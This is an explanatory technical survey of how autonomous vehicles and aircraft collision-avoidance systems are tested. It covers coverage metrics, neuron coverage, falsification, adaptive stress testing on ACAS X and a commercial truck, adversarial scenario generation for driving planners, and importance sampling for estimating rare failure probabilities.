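*WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for tests in learned driving simulators, describes each run along several dimensions, including the ODD, the type of interaction, the level of risk and the kind of failure. Each dimension has a fixed set of categories, or bins, and its coverage is

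(admissible bins that at least one test has reached) / (all admissible bins)

Suppose the ODD dimension combines day and night with clear weather, rain, fog and snow, which makes eight bins. If tests have reached all but fog at night and snow at night, coverage is 6/8, or 75%. Another ten thousand tests on clear days would leave it at 75%. But if the company rules out driving at night in fog or snow, coverage becomes 6/6, or 100%, with no new tests. That change is fair if the car stays off the road in those conditions, but you can't tell from the percentage whether it does.

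*WM-Cov* also counts pairs of bins, such as a type of interaction together with a level of risk, because driving failures often need a particular combination of context and behaviour. It then combines its figures into one weighted score. Full coverage of easy dimensions can hide poor coverage of a dangerous one in that score, so the separate figures are more useful to an engineer looking for gaps.

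Random tests reach common situations quickly and rare ones slowly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the static part of a scenario, such as the road layout, from the movements of the vehicles. Testers often try to cover the static part by choosing random routes on a map. If one route in 10,000 passes through a certain type of junction, testers need about 30,000 random routes for a 95% chance of including one. A tester who chooses the junction first, as the paper proposes, needs only one route. The method works only for features on the map, which doesn't show the road crew's closure.

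### Coverage of a parameter space

Testers can turn a logical scenario into a grid by dividing each parameter's range into steps. Parameter-space coverage is the fraction of the grid's cells that contain at least one test.

The share of cells tested depends heavily on the step size. Five parameters with ten steps each make 100,000 cells, so 1,000 tests can cover at most 1% of them. If an engineer halves the step size, there are 3.2 million cells, and the same tests cover at most 0.03%. With only two steps per parameter, there are 32 cells, and 1,000 tests could easily cover them all.

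A covered cell can still contain a failure. Suppose one cell includes all viewing distances from 50 to 100 metres, and its only test uses 90 metres. The car stops in time and the cell counts as covered, but at 60 metres the car would have hit the cones. The tester has merged a dangerous case with an ordinary one, like a planner that groups states.

### Ten parameters with four values each

Combinatorial testing takes a list of parameters, each with a few possible values, and covers every combination of values for any chosen number of parameters, such as every pair. Ten parameters with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 complete combinations, which are too many to run on a test track and would take a lot of computing even in simulation.

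Pairwise, or 2-way, coverage is the fraction of all possible pairs of values that have appeared together in at least one test. Ten parameters with four values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values in all. One test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of parameters. Covering all 720 takes at least 16 tests, because each test covers only one of the 16 pairs of values for any two parameters. In practice, a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

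Choosing the tests carefully improves coverage. Thirty random tests would have about an 86% chance of including any given pair, so they would miss about 104 of the 720 pairs on average.

In general, t-way coverage counts combinations of t values. For k parameters with v values each, the bottom number is C(k, t) × vᵗ, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters out of k. Suppose 30 tests cover all the pairs. They can include only a limited share of the larger combinations:

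| Values that must occur together | Possible combinations | Most that 30 tests can include |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | all |
| 3 | 7,680 | 3,600 (47%) |
| 4 | 53,760 | 6,300 (12%) |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 30 (0.003%) |

Suppose the car fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and a truck is driving alongside. The 30 tests include each pair of these conditions but may never combine all three. If a failure needs three values picked at random, the tests have at least a 53% chance of missing it, even though pairwise coverage is 100%. Covering all triples would take at least 64 tests and usually more. The method assumes that most failures need only a few particular values at once, and t should be large enough to include them.

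Tests can't cover a value that isn't on the list, however large t is. Suppose one parameter is the condition of the right lane, with the values "dry", "wet", "icy" and "blocked by a vehicle". Adding "coned off" as a fifth value raises the number of pairs from 720 to 756, and coverage falls from 100% to 95%. If the team had instead left out a whole parameter, such as roadworks, adding it with four values, including "none", would raise the number of pairs from 720 to 880. The existing tests were all run without roadworks, so they would cover 760 of these, or 86%. In both cases the tests had the same gaps before the addition, when measured coverage was 100%.

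In its review of earlier work, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the related criticism that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine how much coverage is meaningful. An engineer has to choose the parameters, their values and t before calculating coverage.

### Counting neurons

A neural network has no separate lines of code for each situation, so researchers looked for something else inside it to count. A network consists of neurons, small units that each turn the numbers they receive into one output. In ordinary software, testers measure the share of a program's statements that their tests have run, because a faulty statement does no harm until it runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied the same idea to networks and defined neuron coverage as

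(neurons whose output exceeded a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons in the network)

In one example, a picture of a red car activates five of a small network's eight neurons, so the test covers 62.5% of them. Ordinary pictures of cars and faces rarely activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together. If the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, testers who use only ordinary pictures won't find out.

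Later researchers proposed many variants. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys them, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the criteria with a view to using them on language models. The main kinds differ in what they count:

| Criterion | What testers count | What they divide by |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of the neurons' usual output ranges that tests have reached | k sections for every neuron |
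| Boundary coverage | Upper and lower limits of those ranges that tests have exceeded | Two limits for every neuron |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that have exceeded their upper limit | All neurons |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that were among the k most active in their layer in at least one test | All neurons |
| Surprise coverage | Intervals of distance from the training data that tests have reached | All the intervals chosen |
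| t-way neuron coverage | Combinations of active and inactive neurons, in groups of t | All such combinations |

Neural Coverage, a criterion from 2023, adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary across the tests and how strongly they vary together, but it has no total to divide this sum by. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that the sum can go down when testers add tests. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

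The criterion's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the figure. But then the result depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found that changing the order reduced it by up to 10.42%. The figure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

Most of the other criteria avoid these problems because they count items from a fixed list, but the list describes the network rather than situations on the road. Pictures of ordinary traffic might activate every neuron in the freeway car's object detector, which would give 100% neuron coverage even if none of the pictures showed a cone. If the detector treats cones as litter, a picture of cones may activate only neurons that a picture of litter has already activated.

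### Does higher neuron coverage expose more faults?

Neuron coverage could still be useful if raising it tended to expose faults, and early papers reported that it did. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation. The test generators in those papers searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail, and this search probably found the faults regardless of coverage.

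*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this more directly by adding a reward for higher neuron coverage to a standard method for creating adversarial examples. The resulting tests exposed fewer defects and looked less natural, and the network's answers to them were less evenly distributed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar result by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided generator. The networks' quality did not improve in step with coverage, and the generator was less effective than the standard method.

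*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) measured the coverage of many test sets and checked whether those with higher coverage contained more faults. One experiment used 200 sets of 1,000 images each, drawn from a common image collection. The correlation between one advanced coverage criterion and the share of adversarial images in a set was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. The paper's main experiments, on five other criteria, didn't find a moderate or strong positive correlation either.

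Kim and colleagues would not treat such a result alone as evidence against coverage. A set made up entirely of unusual cases can expose many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested, so a low coverage figure would be correct. In their view, a good test set needs ordinary, borderline and adversarial cases. That is fair, but it also means that a high coverage figure isn't evidence that the tests would have found the faults.

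*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) used a more realistic definition of a fault. It grouped the images that a network got wrong into clusters of similar errors and treated each cluster as one fault. To check the clusters, the researchers retrained the network on most of one cluster, then tested it on the rest of that cluster and on the other clusters. For one network, average accuracy rose from zero to 67% on the same cluster, compared with 28% on the others. So the clusters corresponded roughly to separate faults.

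They then drew 60 random test sets of each of several sizes and compared coverage with the number of faults in each set. For the original neuron coverage, only 2 of 20 correlations across four networks were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce about one. A measure of how varied the images were did better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39, which are still weak but were consistent across networks and set sizes.

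Variety in the inputs therefore seems a better guide than activity in the network. Kim and colleagues also report a strong correlation with faults for Input Domain Coverage, which applies combinatorial testing to features that a second network has learned from the data. Because no engineer has to list the features, the method could find parameters nobody had thought of. But if the data contain no cones, the second network is unlikely to learn a feature for them.

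These experiments provide only indirect evidence about rare events on the road. Most treat adversarial examples as faults, but those are images altered slightly to fool the system, whereas a road crew is a real part of the scene. The clusters of errors are closer to real failures, but they came from small pictures of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles. They were also common enough to appear in random sets of 100 to 1,000 images, unlike a one-in-a-million road closure.

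### When to stop testing

The companies in Song and colleagues' interviews use coverage, but none relies on it alone. Two of the specialists said coverage and performance measures help them decide whether to test more. Others mentioned requirements set before the tests, mileage targets and the judgement of experienced engineers. Time and money also limit the amount of testing. Several companies keep adding scenarios from road data and automatic generators, but none of the specialists knew of an established way to tell when coverage is sufficient.

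Nine people is a small sample, and seven were existing contacts of the researchers. But the nine came from six countries, mostly from large manufacturers, and the 2024 seminar had reached a similar conclusion. The experts there found coverage hard even to define, because both the cars and their surroundings keep changing. Troubitsyna and colleagues list coverage of the requirements and of the code as alternatives, but it is unclear how either relates to coverage of the real world. For example, tests could run every line of a program that has no code for lane closures.

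### Choosing which rare events to simulate

Simulation is the usual way to test rare events without waiting for them. A tester can create 1,000 lane closures in an afternoon, whereas a car would need about a billion trips to meet that many. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, accept this advantage but point out that it applies only to known events. Someone still has to find out which rare events matter, and even a perfectly realistic simulator can't do that. A simulator could run enough miles to show statistically that a car was safe and still leave out some kinds of situation.

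Fixing every fault found in simulation still leaves gaps in the testing. Koopman and colleagues apply the "pesticide paradox", an idea from software testing. After enough rounds of fixing, the car passes every test, but this shows only that it has none of the faults those tests can detect. It may still fail in situations only slightly different from the ones tested.

According to Koopman and colleagues, simulation lets ordinary cars with human drivers cover many of the road miles needed to observe rare events, though it doesn't reduce the number of miles. If 100,000 cars each recorded two trips a day, together they would meet a one-in-a-million closure about once every five days. The recordings would have to include uneventful driving, because most people calmly change lanes when they see the cones.

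Field data can keep extending the list of situations for as long as the cars are in use. The National Academies want every safety-critical system in an open world to have such an "outer loop", in which engineers detect something new, collect data on it, and retrain and retest the system. The first car to encounter a new hazard will still be unprepared for it, unless the car can detect that something is unfamiliar and respond cautiously.

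Structured lists can help testers find some hazards earlier. A reader who commented on *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* suggested asking experienced testers to work out the dimensions along which scenarios can differ, then choosing representative cases for each region. Every failure should prompt a search for related scenarios and missing dimensions. After a crash into a traffic cone, for example, testers would add a parameter for roadworks, with values for barriers, diggers and people directing traffic. The reader admitted that even then nobody could be sure they had covered everything.

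The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently, since close agreement between them would be a good sign. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what every team missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 80 hazardous situations and another lists 60, with 48 on both lists. The second team found 48 of the first team's 80, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazardous situations, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 92, so both teams missed about eight.

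The estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated. If both used the same ODD template, they might have 58 situations in common, and the same calculation would put the number missing at only one. The true number could be much higher, because a template with no row for temporary changes to the road would lead both teams to miss the same situations.

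## Generating scenarios and searching for failures

A list of scenarios can include a lane closure, but tests based on it can still miss the dangerous cases. The logical scenario for roadworks had 270,592 concrete versions, and the car might hit a cone in only a few of them. Search programs look for those few by running a simulator, measuring how close each run came to a failure, and using the result to choose the next run.

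Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals for this kind of testing. Falsification looks for any run that breaks the safety requirement. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing run with the highest probability under the environment model. Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all failing runs, which needs sampling methods that correct for a search's bias towards failures.

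### Falsification

A car passes the test whether it stops 2 metres or 60 metres short of the cones, so a pass doesn't indicate how close the car came to failing. Falsification replaces the pass/fail result with a number that measures the distance to failure, and a search program looks for scenarios that make that number as small as possible.

For roadworks, the number could be the gap between the car and the first cone when the car stops. Suppose the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and reacts instantly. At 30 metres per second, with the first cone visible from 120 metres, it stops 64 metres short of the cone. The program changes one parameter at a time and keeps any change that shrinks the gap. Raising the speed to 35 leaves 43 metres. Moving the cones closer together makes no difference. Cutting the viewing distance to 100 metres leaves 23, and cutting it to 80 leaves 3. At 70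 the car hits the cones, so the program has found a failure in six runs.

Real searches have many more parameters, which often take new values every second, and the gap doesn't shrink as steadily. Many programs therefore use methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse run to avoid getting stuck.

For more complicated requirements, testers can write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. For example, the rule against near mid-air collisions forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. A program can then use the formula to compute the distance to failure, called robustness. At each moment, it takes the larger of the two margins (horizontal distance minus 500 feet and vertical distance minus 100 feet), because one positive margin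 is enough for safety. The robustness is the smallest of these values over the whole run, and a negative value means a near collision occurred.

The units can distort the search. If the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 250 vertically, and the limits are 500 and 100 feet, the margins are 200 and 150 feet. The larger margin, here the horizontal one, sets the score, so a small change in altitude has no effect on it. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.4 and 1.5, and the vertical margin then sets the score. Corso and colleagues note that rescaling requires knowing the range of each variable, which testers may not know in advance.

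The choice of distance measure can also hide a failure. If a tester measures only the distance to other vehicles, that distance can stay large while the car drives through traffic cones. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification finds many failures that are useless to an engineer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No software could avoid that crash, and a search can nearly always produce something like it. The paper's method, adaptive stress testing (AST), looks for the most likely failure instead.

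AST treats the search as a Markov decision process of its own, with the roles reversed:

| | Planning for the freeway car | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| State | Speed, lane and gap | Everything in the simulator, including the car's software |
| Action | Brake, accelerate or change lane | A disturbance, such as a van braking hard |
| Reward | Higher for safe, quick trips | Higher for failures that result from likely disturbances |

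The reward has three parts. A run that ends in a failure receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero. A run that ends without a failure receives a penalty equal to its miss distance, which is how far it was from failing. At every earlier step, the searcher receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in state s. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable.

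Here are three invented runs of three steps each:

| Run | Probabilities of the disturbances | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van drifts into the lane, and the car hits it | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| A van brakes violently at the end, and the car hits it | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0001 | 0.000025 | −10.6 |
| Ordinary traffic, and the car misses the van by 2 metres | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | −2.1 |

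The harmless run scores −4.1 with no bonus and a penalty of 1 per metre, which is higher than the score of either crash. If the tester raises the penalty to 100 per metre, the harmless run scores about −202, and the drifting van has the highest score. The penalty for missing therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the improbability of the failure.

Lee and colleagues tested software they received as a compiled program, so they couldn't read or set its internal state. They controlled the simulator's random seeds instead. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same disturbance. To return to an earlier moment, they replayed the seeds that led to it.

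The program builds a tree of seed sequences, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At a point it has visited before, it either tries a new seed or picks the old one with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the program has chosen the seed there, and c is a constant. The square root gives an advantage to seeds that it has seldom tried. On reaching a new point, the program adds it to the tree, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. A further rule limits how fast new seeds enter the tree, so that the program retries promising ones. With the published settings, it has tried about 25 different seeds after 100 visits to a point.

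### Near collisions in prototypes of ACAS X

The best-known use of AST was on prototypes of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that engineers have also tried to prove safe. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers before the standards body RTCA accepted the system as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

The first search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of American radar records. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. In one case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so that pilot began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft. Other cases required a sharp turn together with a steep descent, or a pilot who at first flew in the opposite direction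 to the advice.

With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and some of these revealed a coordination problem. When ACAS X advises one aircraft to climb, it sends a message so that the other will not climb as well. These messages pass between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly above and below it. In the cases AST found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system instructed all three to hold the same climb rate, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew that pairwise messages could cause this, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

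The starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose the disturbances, so the figures of 18% and 25% are not failure rates. In the remaining encounters, it is unknown whether the search missed a failure or no failure was possible.

Each path also has a probability density, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the crossing during the pilot's delay. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino of NASA warn that readers can mistake such numbers for evidence of very low risk. The density of one exact path changes if you measure climb rates in metres instead of feet, and it leaves out the slightly different paths that also end in a collision.

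Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS by running a simulator for each system from the same seeds. They rewarded the search when one system failed and the other kept the aircraft well apart. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision only under ACAS X. A second search of the same size, with the systems swapped, found 39 paths that ended in a near collision only under TCAS.

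Ten paths from one encounter can be close variants of each other, so counting encounters is more informative. The failures came from 10 encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. In ordinary simulations of large sets of encounters, the probability of near collision was also lower under ACAS X than under TCAS, by 17% to 54%. The search also showed why the systems failed. ACAS X issues its advice later, to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its advice just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, which brought them back together.

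### What the simulator left out

The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find a near collision that depended on a faulty distance reading. The pilots always followed the advice, responding exactly five seconds after it first appeared and usually three seconds after any change to it. No seed can produce an eight-second delay, so the simulator leaves out pilots who take that long.

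The simulator left out traffic alerts, which point out nearby aircraft to real pilots before the system gives any instruction. Lee and colleagues think this omission made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft more common in the model than in reality. But it also ruled out failures that begin with an alert, such as when a pilot looks for the wrong aircraft and turns towards the one that triggered the alert.

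Each search kept its starting position fixed. The three-aircraft encounters all began with the aircraft on a circle, heading for the centre, so they produced none of the failures with high turn rates that appeared with two aircraft.

### A commercial truck

Researchers have mostly tried these searches on simple academic driving software, which crashes easily. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial automated truck's software. Torc Robotics, an automated-truck company, supported the study and employs three of its nine authors.

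In the scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The only disturbance is error in the truck software's perception of the car's position. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance. At 50 metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

The researchers compared random sampling with AST and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random numbers into new examples similar to its training data. Here, the training data are sequences of position errors. In each round, DiFS generates sequences, simulates them, keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to another vehicle and retrains the network on those. AST and DiFS each trained on 1,000 runs before the final test.

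| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | not comparable |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Seeing no collisions in 2,000 random runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15%, by the rule of three. A simple standard driving model crashed in 40.1% of its random runs. DiFS produced nine collisions. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car in four of them, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

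AST's 94.6% is less impressive because its collisions needed far less likely errors than DiFS's did. The log-probabilities are hard to compare exactly because the runs differ in length, but Warner and colleagues also conclude that DiFS finds the more likely failures. The reward settings explain part of this difference. In trial runs, raising the fixed penalty for a run without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96%, but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360.

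The probabilities are also doubtful. The noise model treats the errors at successive moments as independent, which makes a long series of errors to the left almost impossible. In a real truck, a misaligned camera could cause such a series. Warner and colleagues present their noise model as an upper limit that a sensor must meet, not as a measurement of a real sensor. But a bell curve has no largest error, so it doesn't rule out any of the extreme sequences that AST found.

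AST's collisions also followed much the same pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. Lipkis and Agogino explain that this follows from AST's goal, because with enough training the best solutions are all slight variations of the single most likely failure. To find other kinds of failure, testers usually run many separate searches from different starting positions, and nothing learned in one search is used in the others.

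Repetition does make a failure easier to diagnose. Warner and colleagues sorted 300 of AST's collisions by their main patterns of error and found three groups. When they replayed each group's typical errors, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. AST had trained on a single cut-in, but its errors also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the car cut in 5 metres nearer or further away. However, the study disturbed only the position of the nearest vehicle, so it did not test what happens when the truck fails to notice a vehicle or encounters a cone.

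### Scenes from crash types, videos and ordinary drives

AST changes what happens in an existing simulator. Scenario generators also supply the scene, drawing on several kinds of material.

Crash records provide types of situation, such as the pre-crash types listed by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which describe what was happening just before a crash. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used a language model to turn descriptions of such types into scenes. The model drafts rules in signal temporal logic, each of which names the vehicle that it may move, but doesn't place any vehicles itself. A checking program returns any errors for repair, and another program then alters existing traffic as little as possible to satisfy the rules.

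The order of these changes matters. Suppose a van has to cut in dangerously and the test car has to respond safely. If the program adjusts both vehicles at once, the rule that keeps the car safe can push the van away and remove the danger. The program therefore fixes the van's path first, against a car that hasn't yet reacted, and then works out the car's response. Zeng and colleagues obtained at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16 crash types that public driving data can represent. The method can't produce types outside those 16, however common they are in crash records.

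Dashcam videos cover far more places than test fleets do. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) converted 4,244 videos of American work zones into simulator scenes, including the cones, barrels and barricades. It set the position and scale of each scene by matching the video to Google Street View. The 2,201 scenes that passed an automatic check became a test for planning software.

This test comes closest to the freeway car's problem, and planners did badly on it. Three planners trained on ordinary driving scored between 18 and 33 out of 100. A planner that follows hand-written rules scored 53, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety layer scored 57.5. Removing all the moving traffic hardly improved the scores, so the main difficulty was the layout of the work zones. The planners tended to follow their mapped lane when the cones led elsewhere. The simulator gave them the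 exact position of every object, so the test didn't measure whether a camera would have recognised the cones. The simulator also puts every object into one of its existing categories, so different kinds of object can end up in the same category.

Recordings of ordinary drives are another source of dangerous scenarios. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions, pick a vehicle from it, and either send that vehicle on a collision course with the test car or leave it stopped in the car's way. They then calculate a path that avoids the collision by steering or braking, for the planner to learn from.

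World models can generate camera images. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) reports that such models drift over long sequences and can show things that make no sense in the scene. It adds that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving. Some systems therefore decide where every vehicle goes before a model generates any images.

### Attacks aimed at one planner

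Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, built a system of this kind, which generates scenes against a particular planner and then retrains the planner on them. They tested it on SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two neural networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car.

Seyam and colleagues first examined why driving planners such as DiffusionDrive crash. A benchmark called NeuroNCAP puts a planner on a collision course with a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions on this benchmark, the planner had detected the other vehicle. The fault was in choosing a path, so the researchers retrained only the part of each planner's network that chooses the path.

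A direct search would have taken too much computing time, because generating a 5.4-second clip for six cameras takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor and a search needs about 60 clips for one attack. The researchers therefore copied the path-choosing part of each planner and attached a small network that feeds it the positions of vehicles and lanes instead of images. The copy takes little computation to run and allows the program to calculate how a small change in the attacker's steering would affect the risk of a collision.

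The program then adjusts the attacker's steering and acceleration to bring it into the planner's path. Extra terms in the objective keep the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the program sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by angle of approach and timing, and keeps the closest attack in each cell.

Next, it holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for an escape. If no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second delay, it rejects the attack as unavoidable, as it did for 15% of attacks. Otherwise, the escape with the most clearance becomes the correct answer for training. A video model draws the images only after these steps.

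The final set had 50 scenes for each planner and took about 100 processor-hours, 30 for the search and 70 for the images. Searching with the real planner would have taken roughly 4,300.

### Plausible, but how likely and how varied?

These generators check that a scene is physically possible, but a possible scene may still be unlikely. Seyam and colleagues' search looks for collisions and has no term for how often drivers behave like the attacker. AST includes such a term, but it is only as accurate as the environment model it relies on.

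Quality checks can also discard the scenes that matter most. Theocharous and colleagues found a feasible collision course in 979 of 1,060 attempts and selected 259 for rendering, of which 188 passed quality control. One check rejected a scene if detection software couldn't find the inserted vehicle in the images, whether the image was faulty or the software had a real weakness. A similar check for cones would remove the scenes in which a detector mistook them for litter.

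Ghosh and colleagues' check has a similar bias. They replay the original drive in the simulator and keep the scene if the drive scores above 90. Since the real drivers caused no accidents, they treat a low score as a sign of errors in the reconstruction. But hard braking and near misses, which they acknowledge are the events they most want to recover, also lower the score. To work on videos of crashes, the check would need a way to tell a real collision from a reconstruction error.

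A program that searches for an escape can wrongly reject a scenario as unavoidable if it considers only what the car can do once the hazard is visible. Suppose cones block the lane 60 metres beyond the crest of a hill, the next lane is full, and the car reaches the crest at 35 metres per second. The car can neither stop in time nor swerve, so the program would reject the scenario, even though a careful driver would have avoided the collision by slowing down before the crest.

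Seyam and colleagues' grid gives some protection against mode collapse, but they keep only the closest attack from each grid, so each recorded street contributes one scene. If head-on attacks usually come closest, most of the final scenes could still be head-on. The grid also measures variety only in angle and timing, so a generator can fill every cell without producing a lane closure. The threat in all 25 cells is a vehicle, as it is in all of Theocharous and colleagues' scenes, whether it moves or stands still.

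### Does training on generated scenes help?

Two of the teams measured collision rates on NeuroNCAP before and after training:

| Planner | Training scenes | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 66.7% | 65.2% |

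The two teams report very different starting rates for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Three of the four rates fell by about half, a large improvement from 50 or 100 scenes.

UniAD barely improved on NeuroNCAP, although it did much better on generated scenes that it hadn't trained on. In those scenes, the average distance between its planned position and the correct one three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0. That test compares one plan with one correct path, whereas on NeuroNCAP the car carries out its plan and replans based on the result, so small errors can build up. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive gained more because they had added evasive manoeuvres to the set of paths it can choose from, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Adding the manoeuvres without any training made SparseDrive worse,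 with collisions in 57.0% of runs.

Training also made SparseDrive worse at matching human drivers on ordinary drives. The distance between its planned path and the human driver's path three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. Its collision rate on NeuroNCAP was lowest after two rounds of training and then rose. Theocharous and colleagues report the version from the second round, and if they used the benchmark to choose it, the result somewhat overstates the benefit of training.

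The gains may be narrow. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes they had made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. A company might therefore have to generate new scenes after every major change to its planner. NeuroNCAP also tests the same general kind of danger as the training scenes, a vehicle in the car's path, so a lower collision rate there is weak evidence about other hazards. Zeng and colleagues also found that training on their scenes reduced failures, but that the size of the reduction depended on how much distance the correct answers kept from the vehicle ahead, not on the generator.

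Ghosh and colleagues trained a planner, PlanTF, on work zones. Before that training, it avoided most collisions by hardly moving, and scored 17.7. Training on scenes from a single city made it drive further along its route, but it also left the permitted lanes more often. Adding scenes from more cities made it leave those lanes less often, and with all 17 cities its score reached about 24. The planner with the rule-based safety layer had scored 57.5 without training on any of these scenes.

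## Estimating the probability of rare failures by sampling

A search can show that a car could hit the cones, but a company deciding whether to release the car also needs to know how often it would hit them. Sampling methods estimate this failure probability by running a simulator many times. Most make failures more common in the simulator than on the road, then correct the estimate for the difference.

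### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

In plain Monte Carlo sampling, a tester draws every run from the environment model and reports the share that fail. Measuring a failure probability P to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/P runs. For P = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁸ runs, or just over three years at one second per run on one processor. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, mention failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, which would take 10¹¹ runs, or more than 3,000 years.

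Sampling already takes a long time for failures that are much more common. In *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) reports running simulations for about a month to compare computer vision models with 99.99% accuracy.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws its runs from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are frequent. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) in the definition of the failure probability gives the correction:

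P = Σ 1{x fails} p(x) = Σ 1{x fails} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x)

The last sum is an average over runs drawn from q. In that average, each failure counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and each safe run still counts as 0. The estimate from n runs is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{xᵢ fails}

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, as long as every failure with positive probability under p also has positive probability under q.

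Suppose a van ahead brakes violently in one run in a million, and the car hits it in those runs and no others. A tester makes the van brake violently in half of all runs. Each crash then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 100 runs there are about 50 crashes, and the estimate is 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/100 = 10⁻⁶. The number of crashes typically varies by about 5 between sets of 100 runs, so the relative error is 10%. Without changing how often the van brakes violently, the tester would need 100 million runs to get the same relative error.

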